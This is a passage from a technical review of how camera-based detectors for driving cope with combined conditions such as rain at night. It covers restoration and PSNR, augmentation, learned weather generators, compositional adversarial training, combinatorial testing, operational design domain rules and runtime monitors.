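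Lin and colleagues ran a closer test, using haze and rain. They tested PromptIR, an older restorer, only on mixtures of haze, rain and noise, which suggests they used a version trained on those three effects one at a time. It scored 22.20 decibels on haze with rain, compared with 29.63 for their own system, which was trained on mixtures.

Single-factor training may not explain this gap of 7 decibels, because OneRestore, which had trained on haze with rain, scored only 17.35 in the same test. It scores 29.99 on that combination in CDD-11, but Lin and colleagues simulate haze and rain differently and apparently did not retrain OneRestore on their version. A change of simulator can therefore lower a model's score by more than 12 decibels even when the model has trained on the combination.

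OneRestore also performs worse on real images. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it scored 24.55 decibels on a dataset of real rain and 17.76 on real low-light photographs, well below its scores for simulated rain and darkness. The scenes also differ, so the simulation doesn't account for all of the difference.

In *Universal Image Restoration Pre-training via Degradation Classification*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report two experiments that suggest why skills learned on single effects may combine badly. In the first, they took a network trained to remove noise and trained it further to remove rain. It scored 4.75 decibels lower than a network trained to remove rain from scratch, so the noise training interfered with learning to remove rain. In the second, they first taught a network to identify the effect in an image. After further training on CDD-11, it scored 26.23 decibels on images with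 darkness, haze and rain, compared with 21.03 for the same network without the identification training.

### Whether a higher PSNR helps a detector

Guo and colleagues justify restoration partly by its value for robot navigation and autonomous driving, but they score the restored images by PSNR and other measures of image quality. Tang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also use such measures in their main comparisons. None of these comparisons tests a detector on the restored images, so they don't show whether a one-decibel gain in PSNR would help a car detect more pedestrians.

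There are good reasons to doubt that restoring the image first would reliably help recognition. In the earlier worked example, a pedestrian on a rainy night had a contrast of 0.028 against noise of 0.02, a ratio of 1.4. Suppose a restorer reverses the exact equations that degraded the image, subtracting the veil of rain and dividing by the share of light that remains. The contrast returns to its daytime value of 0.20, but the noise grows to 0.143. The ratio is still 1.4, so the pedestrian is no easier to separate from the noise, even though the image looks bright again.

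This exact reversal has a PSNR of only 16.9 decibels because of the noise. Suppose another restorer smooths everything and outputs an empty road. If the pedestrian covers 1% of the image, the empty road has a PSNR of 34.0 decibels. The second restorer is far better by PSNR, but a detector could find the pedestrian only in the first image, by combining many noisy pixels.

Erasing a distant pedestrian from a restored photograph barely lowers its PSNR. Such a pedestrian might cover 1,000 of the 777,600 pixels in a CDD-11 image. MoCE-IR averages 26.25 decibels on images that combine darkness and rain. At that score, erasing a pedestrian with a contrast of 0.20 would lower PSNR by about 0.09 decibels. Tang and colleagues' method beats MoCE-IR by 0.70 decibels on the same combination, so a restorer with that lead could erase several such pedestrians per image and still score higher than MoCE-IR.

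PSNR doesn't even agree well with other measures of image quality. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Degradation Discrimination and Generation for Universal Image Restoration*, compared methods for sharpening low-resolution photographs. On one dataset, their method's PSNR was 3 decibels higher than SeeSR's, but SeeSR scored higher on all three measures that don't use the original image, including MUSIQ (68.3 against 61.3). In another test, two versions of the same method differed by only 0.07 decibels in PSNR but scored 0.48 and 0.61 on CLIPIQA, another of these measures. A detector's accuracy might track PSNR, the other measures or neither.

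The rival methods in that comparison included image generators. Hu, Yao and colleagues note that such methods often produce textures that differ from the true ones. This is a further risk in a car, where a plausible but false texture could replace the faint outline of a cyclist or make a lamp's reflection on a wet road look like a vehicle.

Restoration could still help a detector trained only on clear days, because it makes the image more like the training images. In the example above, restoration does not improve the ratio of contrast to noise, but it brings brightness to the levels found in those images. An experiment could test whether this benefit outweighs the harm from artefacts by running one fixed detector on the same rainy-night photographs before and after restoration, with separate scores for small objects.

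The experiment should also include a detector trained directly on unrestored images of rainy nights. A restorer learns from its training data what streets generally look like, but its only information about a particular street comes from the degraded image, which the detector could also use. With enough suitable training images, the detector could in principle do just as well without the restorer.

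## Training models for combinations

The alternative to restoring the image is to train the detector on labelled images of rainy nights or a good substitute for them.

### The arithmetic of scarcity

If 10% of driving takes place in rain and 20% at night, and the two are independent, 2% takes place on rainy nights. Each further effect multiplies the share down. The last two rates here are invented:

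| Conditions | Share of driving | Images in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 20% | 20,000 |
| Night and rain | 2% | 2,000 |
| Night, rain and a dirty lens (5%) | 0.1% | 100 |
| Night, rain, a dirty lens and dazzling headlights (10%) | 0.01% | 10 |

If one image in ten shows a cyclist, the images in the last row include only one cyclist. Real effects are not independent, so the actual shares may be higher or lower, but they still shrink quickly as more effects are combined.

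Reweighting is a common remedy for rare conditions. It multiplies the error on each image by its condition's share of driving divided by that condition's share of the training images, so a condition that makes up 2% of driving but 0.1% of the training images gets a weight of 20. Reweighting can't help with a condition that has no training images, because there are no errors to multiply. Copying rare images can't help either, because there are none to copy.

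Reweighting also helps less than it seems to if the training set has only a few examples of a combination. Five rainy-night images among 50,000 would each get a weight of 200, giving them the combined influence of 1,000 ordinary images, but they would still show only five streets in five showers. A large network can memorize five images, and their error then falls close to zero, so the extra weight has little effect.

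### Chaining image filters

Augmentation can supply the missing combination by altering images that already have labels. RandAugment, which Cubuk and colleagues introduced in 2019, picks a fixed number of operations at random from a list and applies them one after another at a shared strength. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced the same year, runs several short chains of operations on copies of an image and averages the results with the original. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for different versions of one image. Jeon and colleagues found that simple augmentation did best among the methods they compared.

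The standard lists contain operations such as rotation and changes of colour, but no rain. An engineer could add darkness and rain to them, but AugMix would then sometimes apply the two effects in separate chains and average the results, which is not the same as applying both to one image. In the earlier example, a road has brightness 0.40, darkness multiplies it by 0.2 and a streak adds 0.30. The dark copy has brightness 0.08 everywhere, and the rainy copy has 0.40 on the road and 0.70 in the streak. Their average is 0.24 on the road and 0.39 in the streak, a ratio of about 1.6. At night, a streak in the headlights would be almost five times as bright as the road, so the averaged image looks more like a wet, overcast afternoon.

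The images a chain of filters produces depend partly on how many effects it applies. If each of six effects independently has a 50% chance of appearing, 1.6% of the training images stay clean and about a third contain four or more effects. With a 20% chance, 26% stay clean, 39% have one effect, 25% have two and 2% have four or more. The lower rate seems to match most roads better, and it keeps enough clean images to protect performance in ordinary conditions.

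The order is easier to choose, because it can mostly follow the path of the light: first the illumination of the scene, then rain and fog, then drops on the lens, then sensor noise and finally file compression. Shuffling the order at random adds variety, but it also produces some images that no camera would record.

Severity is harder to choose. If the software draws two severities independently from five levels, one pair in 25 has both at the maximum, and the pedestrian in such an image may be impossible to see. The image still has a pedestrian label, so training on it encourages the detector to predict pedestrians from the surroundings.

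Even when all three choices are made well, a filter has only the pixels of the original image to work with. Drawing rain in a headlight beam also requires the positions of the lamps and the distance to each drop, and drawing a wet road requires information about which surfaces are flat and what they would reflect. Adding rain to real night photographs, as Guan and colleagues did, gets the lamps and the darkness right but usually leaves the road dry.

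### One learned generator per effect

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* replaces hand-written filters with generators that learn an effect from photographs. Its generators use a method called MUNIT, which needs two collections of images, such as clear and snowy ones. The images need no labels, and no scene has to appear in both collections.

1. An encoder splits each image into a content code, which describes what is in the scene, and a style code, which describes the conditions.
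2. A decoder for each collection learns to rebuild its images from the two codes.
3. To add snow to a clear image, the generator keeps the content code, draws a snowy style code at random and passes both to the snowy decoder.

Different style codes give different snow, so one labelled photograph yields many training images with the same label.

For a combination, the researchers train one generator per effect and feed the output of one into the other:

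G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

Here x is the image and δ is the style code. The classifier then trains on each original image and three randomly generated versions of it. Like the modular network of Mason and colleagues, this method has one component per effect, but it uses the components only during training, so the classifier doesn't need a list of the effects in each image.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on images with both effects. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers:

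| Dataset | Effects in the test images | Ordinary training | Composed generators | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Higher brightness, higher contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness, lower contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness, snow | 53.3 | 58.3 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness, fog | 50.3 | 58.8 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast, fog | 8.4 | 23.2 | 14.8 |

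Composing the generators helped in every case, though accuracy with low contrast and fog was still poor. Both effects shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as darkness and the veil of rain did in the earlier example.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from combining effects, because the comparison network trained only on unaltered images. A network trained on snow and brightness separately might have gained just as much, but the experiment didn't include one. The paper's single-effect tests can't settle this because their severities evidently differ from those in the combined tests. The ordinary network scored only 8.7% in fog alone, but 50.3% with fog and higher brightness together. The ImageNet combinations use the mildest or second-mildest level of each corruption, and higher brightness is the opposite of nighttime conditions. Only the SVHN test uses naturally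 occurring variation.

For rainy nights, an engineer would train one generator to turn day into night and another to turn dry streets into wet ones, then run them in sequence. The second generator would receive images unlike those it trained on. If the rain generator ran second, it might well add pale daytime streaks to a dark street. Where unlabelled photographs of rainy nights exist, training a single generator on the whole combination may be simpler, and collecting such photographs is much cheaper than labelling them.

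A generator can also be useful for data it wasn't trained on. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a generator to darken images of German traffic signs, then used it to train a classifier on a different collection of signs. The classifier's accuracy on dark images rose from 47.6% to as much as 73.0%.

### Learned snow and rain on traffic signs

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on weather in *From Snow to Rain*. They trained small networks to recognize 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested them in snow and in rain at five severities, but never in both at once. Their results therefore show only how well a learned generator imitates a single effect, though any system that combines effects depends on that ability.

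They compared three ways of choosing the generated weather for each training image. Random choice draws one style code. Worst-of-ten draws ten and keeps the one that causes the largest error. Adversarial choice starts from one style code and adjusts it in ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the error. This table gives accuracy in per cent at the harshest severity of rain, with generators trained on rain at level 2 or level 5:

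| Training | Generator at level 2 | Generator at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst-of-ten | – | 59.5 |
| Adversarial choice | 70.2 | 62.8 |

Ordinary training on clear images reached 57.9%. Random training on the harshest rain improved on that by just over a point, while training on milder rain improved on it by eight. In the harshest snow, however, training on harsher snow gave two or three points more than training on milder snow. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the corruption. This makes training for combinations harder to plan, because a severity that suits rain alone may not suit rain in the dark.

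They recommend random choice because it takes less computation and gives comparable results. The results were comparable in snow, where the methods scored 76.1% and 75.8% at the harshest level. In rain, however, the best adversarial version beat the best random one by 4.1 points, a statistically significant difference.

AugMix scored 29.7% in the harshest rain, 28 points below ordinary training. This result does not support strong conclusions.

 

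The researchers left out AugMix's consistency training and used one small network on 32-by-32-pixel images. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* also reports AugMix accuracy of about 1% or less on three ImageNet corruptions with 50 classes, below the 2% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with that comparison.

The rain in this dataset is artificial, so the generator learned to imitate the output of another program. Even the best networks were badly overconfident. After adversarial training on level 5 rain, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 20 percentage points in the harshest rain.

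### Training on the worst combination

Random sampling produces many combinations that a network already handles. Adversarial training instead searches at each step for the change to the input that most increases the network's error, then trains on the result. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) extends this method from one kind of change to several at once and calls the extension generalized adversarial training.

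They used six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and tiny changes to individual pixels. Each of the first five has a single strength δ, which the search adjusts as follows:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ))

L is the network's error, α is the step size, and "clip" keeps δ within its permitted range. If slightly brightening the image increases the error, δ goes up by α, and otherwise it goes down by α. For brightness, the range is −0.2 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each step is about 0.07. After seven steps, the search moves on to the next change, starting from the altered image. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the strengths at once, which generally produced weaker attacks.

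Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try for every image, so the search keeps a table with a weight for each change at each position in the order. It builds a blended image by applying a weighted mixture of all six changes at each position, then calculates which weights would increase the error if they were larger. It adjusts the weights, keeping the sum of every row and column at 1, and picks the single order that best fits them.

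The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns are for the worst combinations that the search could find:

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Five changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, pixel changes only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| | Generalized, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| | Generalized, searched order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
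| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, pixel changes only | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| | Generalized, random order | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Adversarial training on pixel changes alone halved accuracy on a combination of the other five effects, so training a network to resist one effect can make it more fragile to a combination of others. Generalized training did much better on both kinds of combination. Searching during training for the order in which to apply the effects added only 0.6 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and lengthened training from about 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics cards.

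Generalized training lowers clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. If every ImageNet image were either clean or a worst-case mixture of the five changes, the mixtures would have to make up about 47% of images before generalized training gave the higher average accuracy. At the 2% share of rainy nights in the first table, ordinary training would give a much higher average. A manufacturer might still accept some loss of daytime accuracy to avoid missing pedestrians on rainy nights, but 16 points is a large loss.

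Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on changes with random strengths and orders. With a wider network, the best result from this random training was 47.5% on the worst combinations of five changes, compared with 67.8% for generalized training. But the test uses the same search as generalized training, which gives that method an advantage. Random combinations may prepare a network nearly as well for ordinary bad weather, which isn't selected to target the network's weak points.

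All six changes appear together in the training images, so these networks resemble jointly trained references, and the results don't show that networks can generalize from single effects. None of the changes is a weather effect. Rain has thousands of drops and no single strength to adjust, but a learned generator reduces it to a style code. The adversarial method in the traffic-sign study searches over that code in much the same way.

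### Which combinations to collect

Real images avoid the flaws of filters and generators, but collecting them costs money. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving, a car that records at random has to collect 50,000 images to get 1,000 of rainy nights, while a driver who goes out only on rainy nights needs to collect just 1,000. Developers then have to decide which combinations are worth a dedicated trip.

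Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, studied this choice for robot arms that learn from demonstrations. They compared several patterns of collection, two of which are easy to translate to driving. "L" starts from a base condition and varies one factor at a time, which is single-factor training. "Stair" changes one factor, keeps the new value, then changes the other, and so on. With four levels of light and four of rain, each pattern covers seven of the 16 combinations:

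| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | L, Stair | L, Stair | L | L |
| **Light rain** | L | Stair | Stair | |
| **Moderate rain** | L | | Stair | Stair |
| **Heavy rain** | L | | | Stair |

The L and Stair patterns each have seven conditions and include every level of light and rain. In the earlier small model, L leaves the interaction weight w3 undetermined. Five of the Stair conditions combine reduced light with rain, so they provide evidence about the interaction.

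In simulation, Gao and colleagues gave each factor ten values. With two factors, training on data collected with either L or Stair gave nearly the same success rate as training on all combinations, but took 20 changes to the set-up instead of 100. With five factors, only Stair did substantially better than choosing combinations at random. It was also the only pattern that improved much when they doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000.

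They then trained a real arm to put a fork in a container, varying the fork, its position, the container, the table's height and its texture. They collected 160 demonstrations in one kitchen and tested the arm in two others. Some policies also used BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. The table gives successes in 40 attempts:

| Pattern of collection | Existing data throughout training | Existing data first, then only new data | New data only |
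|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 | 21 | 0 |
| L | 24 | 15 | 11 |
| One combination only | 1 | 0 | – |

Stair did better than L with the existing data and worse without it. The comparison covers one task with five attempts per condition, so the differences between Stair and L could partly be chance. The failure of the policies that practised with one combination is much clearer.

Success also depended on which factors were paired. In the original kitchen, the L policy with existing data succeeded on eight of nine new combinations of fork and table texture, but only two of nine for fork position and table height. Gao and colleagues suggest that position and height combine badly because both change how the arm must grasp the fork, and they recommend collecting data more exhaustively for such pairs. By the same reasoning, a limited budget for collecting driving data should go to effects that change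 each other, such as darkness and rain, before pairs that act on different parts of the image.

### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of a simple object, such as its shape and colour, and tested them on combinations absent from training. They varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations.

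With three values per property and few combinations, four times as many training images made little difference. Accuracy on new pairs remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. More combinations helped far more:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

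The number of combinations in training also affected the networks' internal representations. With many combinations, the representation of an object became close to the sum of one vector for its shape and one for its colour. With fewer, a classifier trained on every combination could still identify both properties from the representation, but the representations of new pairs didn't match the sum of their shape and colour vectors.

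This matches the result from the simulated robot arm, where doubling the demonstrations helped a lot only when they covered varied combinations. Another 10,000 images of dry nights may therefore help less than a few hundred of drizzle at dusk. However, the objects in these tests are much simpler than street scenes. Uselis and colleagues also chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, which somewhat inflates the results.

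Needing 75% of combinations is discouraging when there are many effects. More hopefully, Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the internal descriptions are exact sums of sufficiently independent vectors, training on two combinations per value is enough to classify all the others. With ten levels of light and ten of rain, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But if darkness and rain are each simply present or absent, two combinations per value means all four conditions, so this guarantee applies only if the training data already includes rainy nights.

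### What pretraining may already contain

Networks pretrained on large image collections did well in several of the driving tests above, perhaps only because those collections already contained rainy nights. If one image in 100,000 showed a street on a rainy night, a collection of 400 million would contain 4,000 such images, more than the 2,494 in the Diverse Weather Dataset.

Even large image collections lack many combinations. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, and found that most pairs never do. Counting from captions would underestimate the number of rainy nights, since people seldom mention the weather unless it is the subject of the image.

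In tests of pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, all did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch. None was close to perfect on every test, and all improved when the final classifier was trained on more varied combinations. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. These tests also can't rule out that the networks had already seen such combinations, because the pretraining data may well include coloured digits and animals in front of various backgrounds.

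The robot experiments offer better evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation. The policy trained on existing data and varied new data succeeded on 59 of 90 new pairs of values in the original kitchen. The policy trained on varied new data alone succeeded on 28, and the one trained on existing data with only one new combination succeeded on 22. If the existing data had contained the missing combinations, this last policy should have done much better. The existing data seems to have helped the policy use the variation in the new data.

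The kind of pretraining matters too. Gao and colleagues tested two pretrained vision networks with their weights fixed. The arm succeeded on two of 27 new combinations with one network and on none with the other, compared with five for a policy trained from scratch and 15 for one that used the existing robot data. Fixed pretrained features worked well in the driving simulator, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

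A direct test would pretrain one network on a public collection with the rainy-night images removed, and another on an equally large sample that includes them. Both would then train on dry days, dry nights and rainy days. The difference between their scores on rainy nights would estimate how much it helps to include rainy-night images in pretraining. For rainy nights, an engineer may not care where the benefit of pretraining comes from. The source matters for the bottom row of the first table, because a combination with ten images in 100,000 may also be missing from the large collections.

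## Testing combinations and recognizing them in use

Whatever data a detector was trained on, its manufacturer still has to find out whether it works on rainy nights. Passing separate tests in darkness and in rain doesn't show that it does, because some failures occur only when the two are combined.

Averages can hide the gap. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images each from dry days, dry nights and rainy days, and none from rainy nights. A report with one score per factor would list 1,000 images under "night" and 1,000 under "rain", so both would look well tested. Adding a few rainy nights would hardly help, because so few images have little effect on an average. Grouping tests by the number of changed factors, as Mallak and Maalouf did, can also hide a pair of factors that a model handles badly.

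A separate score for every combination would avoid this, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all.

### Twelve tests for 66 pairs

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, covers all the small combinations of values with few tests. Suppose a manufacturer describes driving conditions by five factors:

- weather: dry, rain, snow or fog
- light: day, lit night or unlit night
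- lens: clean or dirty
- dazzling headlights: no or yes
- the pedestrian's clothing: pale or dark

These values allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 conditions, but only 66 pairs of values, such as rain with an unlit night. Each test contains ten pairs, because five factors can form ten pairs. At least 12 tests are necessary, since there are 12 pairs of weather and light and each test contains just one of them. Here is a set of 12 that covers all 66 pairs:

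| Test | Weather | Light | Lens | Dazzling headlights | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | clean | no | pale |
| 2 | dry | lit night | dirty | yes | pale |
| 3 | dry | unlit night | clean | yes | dark |
| 4 | rain | day | dirty | yes | pale |
| 5 | rain | lit night | dirty | no | dark |
| 6 | rain | unlit night | clean | yes | dark |
| 7 | snow | day | clean | yes | dark |
| 8 | snow | lit night | clean | no | pale |
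| 9 | snow | unlit night | dirty | no | pale |
| 10 | fog | day | dirty | no | dark |
| 11 | fog | lit night | clean | yes | dark |
| 12 | fog | unlit night | dirty | no | pale |

Changing one value at a time from test 1 would take nine tests and cover only 42 of the 66 pairs. The 24 missing pairs are exactly those that combine two adverse values.

The 12 tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians only when it is raining, the road is unlit and the lens is dirty. It passes all 12 tests because none of them combines those three conditions. Test 6 is the only one with rain on an unlit night, and its lens is clean. Tests 4 and 5 combine rain with a dirty lens, but with more light. Tests 9 and 12 have a dirty lens on an unlit night, but in snow or fog instead of rain.

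A different set of 12 tests would not solve this. Each pair of weather and light can appear only once, with either a clean or a dirty lens, so half of the 24 combinations of weather, light and lens are always missing. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 24 tests.

The 2022 paper *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* measures such gaps by combinatorial coverage, the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set. Combinations that can't occur, such as snow at 30°C, are not valid. The 12 tests have full coverage for t = 2, but for t = 3 they contain 105 of 164 combinations, or 64%.

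The same measure works for training data. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used it to help predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. Training data that includes darkness and rain only separately lacks one of the four pairs of light and weather, the rainy night. The measure shows this gap whether rainy nights make up 10% of driving or 0.1%, whereas comparing average images might barely reveal it at 0.1%.

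Coverage is a crude measure because it relies on broad classes such as "rain". A single image is also enough to mark a combination as covered, although a detector is unlikely to learn much from one.

### Whether few factors cause most failures

Testing only small combinations makes sense if few failures depend on large ones. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this is true of conventional software. In studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST calls this the interaction rule. For strong assurance, it suggests testing all combinations of four to six values, not just pairs.

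The rule summarizes observations and has not been proven. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an earlier summary of six studies, gives a maximum of four to six factors but calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

NIST gives the example of a software fault that occurs when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. Such a fault usually comes from particular lines of code, and every test that meets both conditions will trigger it. A neural network may behave differently. It has no line of code for rainy nights, and it may detect one pedestrian in the rain and miss the next.

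Many small losses can also add up to a failure. In the earlier worked example, the pedestrian's contrast was 10 times the noise on a clear day, and the detector needed a ratio of at least 1.8. Suppose each of six effects lowers the ratio by 30%. Any four of them leave a ratio of 2.4, so the detector would pass every test with up to four effects, but any five leave 1.7, so it would fail every test with five. Mason and colleagues' networks also kept losing accuracy as the number of corruptions rose, with no sign that pairs or triples accounted for most of the loss.

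NIST nevertheless recommends the approach for self-driving cars. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* argues that the usual ways of measuring how thoroughly tests exercise a program don't suit neural networks, so measuring how well the tests cover input conditions may be the only way to judge whether there are enough of them. The page cites a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. This fits a limit of six factors, but one crash can't establish that limit. NIST describes assurance for systems with neural networks as an unsolved problem.

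In a 2023 comparison of testing methods for driving software by Klück and colleagues, which NIST summarizes, tests that covered combinations of three values found every type of fault under study. Random testing and a method that searches for failures didn't do so in every experiment. But the comparison tested whole driving systems, so it doesn't show how many factors cause a neural network's own errors.

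*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports a less favourable result. Its test sets covered combinations of two, three and four values, but the scores on them didn't reproduce the quality criteria the developer had supplied. Unlike the training data, the sets spread tests roughly evenly over the possible conditions. This shows that such a set is a poor way to estimate average performance, but not that it is poor at finding failures, which is its main purpose.

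Researchers have also studied whether gaps in coverage predict errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) addresses this question and acknowledges published criticism of coverage measures for deep learning. Slides from a workshop held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe the approach as promising but list empirical studies as "planned". None of this work establishes that the interaction rule holds for learned models. A manufacturer can use combinatorial testing to find gaps, but it can't assume that a detector that handles every pair of conditions will also handle every set of five.

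### Enough images of a rare combination

A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same input, so one test per combination can be enough. One image per combination is weak evidence of how well a detector works, because a detector that works on only half of rainy-night images would still pass a single-image test half the time.

More images narrow the uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true detection rate:

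(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct detections, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If engineers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

| Correct detections | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58.4% to 91.9% |

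Both tests give a score of 80%, but the smaller one can't distinguish a detector that misses two-fifths of pedestrians from one that misses fewer than a tenth. Even 200 images may not be enough. If the manufacturer requires a detection rate of at least 75%, as in an earlier example, a score of 160 out of 200 doesn't show that the detector meets that requirement, because the interval extends slightly below 75%.

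These intervals assume that the images are independent, which is seldom true of video. Suppose the 200 images come from ten drives with 20 images each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 42 independent images. The interval then widens to roughly 66% to 89%. Adding 20 images from each of ten new drives would narrow it much more than adding 200 images from the same ten.

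With 200 images per test, the 12 tests above would need 2,400 images, and all 96 conditions would need 19,200. Finding the images may be harder than testing them. At the 0.1% share assumed earlier for rainy nights with a dirty lens, a car that records at random has to collect 200,000 images to get 200 from that condition.

Testing many conditions also produces some misleading results by chance. Among 96 separate 95% intervals, about five would be expected to miss the true rate. Engineers should therefore retest the worst-looking combination on new images before they redesign anything. If it fails again, they should be careful when deciding which effect caused the failure, because Sobolewski and colleagues found that correcting one effect at a time can make each look nearly harmless.

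### Which conditions a manufacturer declares

Even after a large test programme, there will be combinations of conditions that a manufacturer can't vouch for, and it can exclude these from use. An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. It might include motorways in dry weather but exclude snow.

An operational design domain (ODD) that lists a separate range for each condition can allow combinations that were never tested. Suppose an ODD allows driving by day and night, and in rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. It then allows driving in the heaviest permitted rain on an unlit road at midnight, even if the manufacturer tested heavy rain only by day. A conditional rule could allow driving on unlit roads at night only in rain of up to 2 millimetres per hour, and keep the 10-millimetre limit elsewhere.

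Current standards provide ways to write such rules. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe an ODD. It covers rainfall and illumination under separate headings, but also has clauses on conditional statements and on relationships between attributes. OpenODD, a format from the industry standards body ASAM (2025), lets engineers write rules that include or exclude particular conditions in a form that software can read. It can also describe the conditions around a car at a given moment, so a program could compare them with the declared limits.

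The draft of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2022) provides a format for stating combinations of conditions but doesn't require anyone to test them. It explicitly excludes basic test procedures and requirements for monitoring the operational design domain (ODD).

Regulators rely heavily on the manufacturer's own account of the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in, called its operational design domain (ODD). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft rules require manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, but it mentions no separate duty to state every combination of the two.

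A co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the draft rules for automated driving systems (ADS) rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to a meeting record for the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. A manufacturer could make rainy nights a central part of that evidence, or say little about them unless an authority asked.

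The UN guidance does at least address dependencies. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a research group at the University of Warwick, amends a sentence about links between parts of the ODD to clarify that their values can also depend on one another. For example, the limit on rain could depend on whether it is night. UNECE was still revising the guidance in September 2026, so it is uncertain whether a manufacturer will have to state such links for every pair of conditions.

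*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces and explains its testing requirements. The manufacturer must describe how it keeps the vehicle free from unreasonable risk when conditions such as inclement weather, dust or ice affect its performance. Authorities may judge the tests by their coverage and by minimum thresholds "for various metrics", which this passage does not specify. Pairwise coverage of weather and light would be one reasonable metric. The authority itself makes spot checks, which could easily miss a rare combination if the manufacturer's own plan leaves it out.

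### Monitors that check conditions on the road

A declared limit on night-time rain is useful only if the car can detect when it has crossed that limit. A runtime monitor is meant to do this by running alongside the detector and raising an alarm when the conditions or the detector's behaviour look unsafe.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surrounding context, the flow of data, the model itself and its outputs. One common approach compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image is too different. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, cites several ways to measure this difference, including the distance from the new image's features to those of its nearest neighbours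 in the training data.

A monitor tuned on single effects can easily miss a combination that makes the detector fail. Suppose the detector works up to a severity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in either darkness or rain alone, and the monitor raises an alarm if either effect exceeds 0.8. On a night with darkness and rain both at 0.7, it raises no alarm, even if the detector misses most pedestrians.

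A monitor that flags images far from the training data can still miss a new combination. Suppose each image's features are reduced to two numbers, with dry days at (0, 0), dry nights at (1, 0) and rainy days at (0, 1). A rainy night at (1, 1) is then a distance of 1 from the nearest training images. If unusual streets in familiar conditions are up to 1.2 from their nearest training images, an engineer who wants few false alarms will set the threshold at 1.2, and the monitor will accept the rainy night. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would catch it, but would also cause false alarms on some of those streets.

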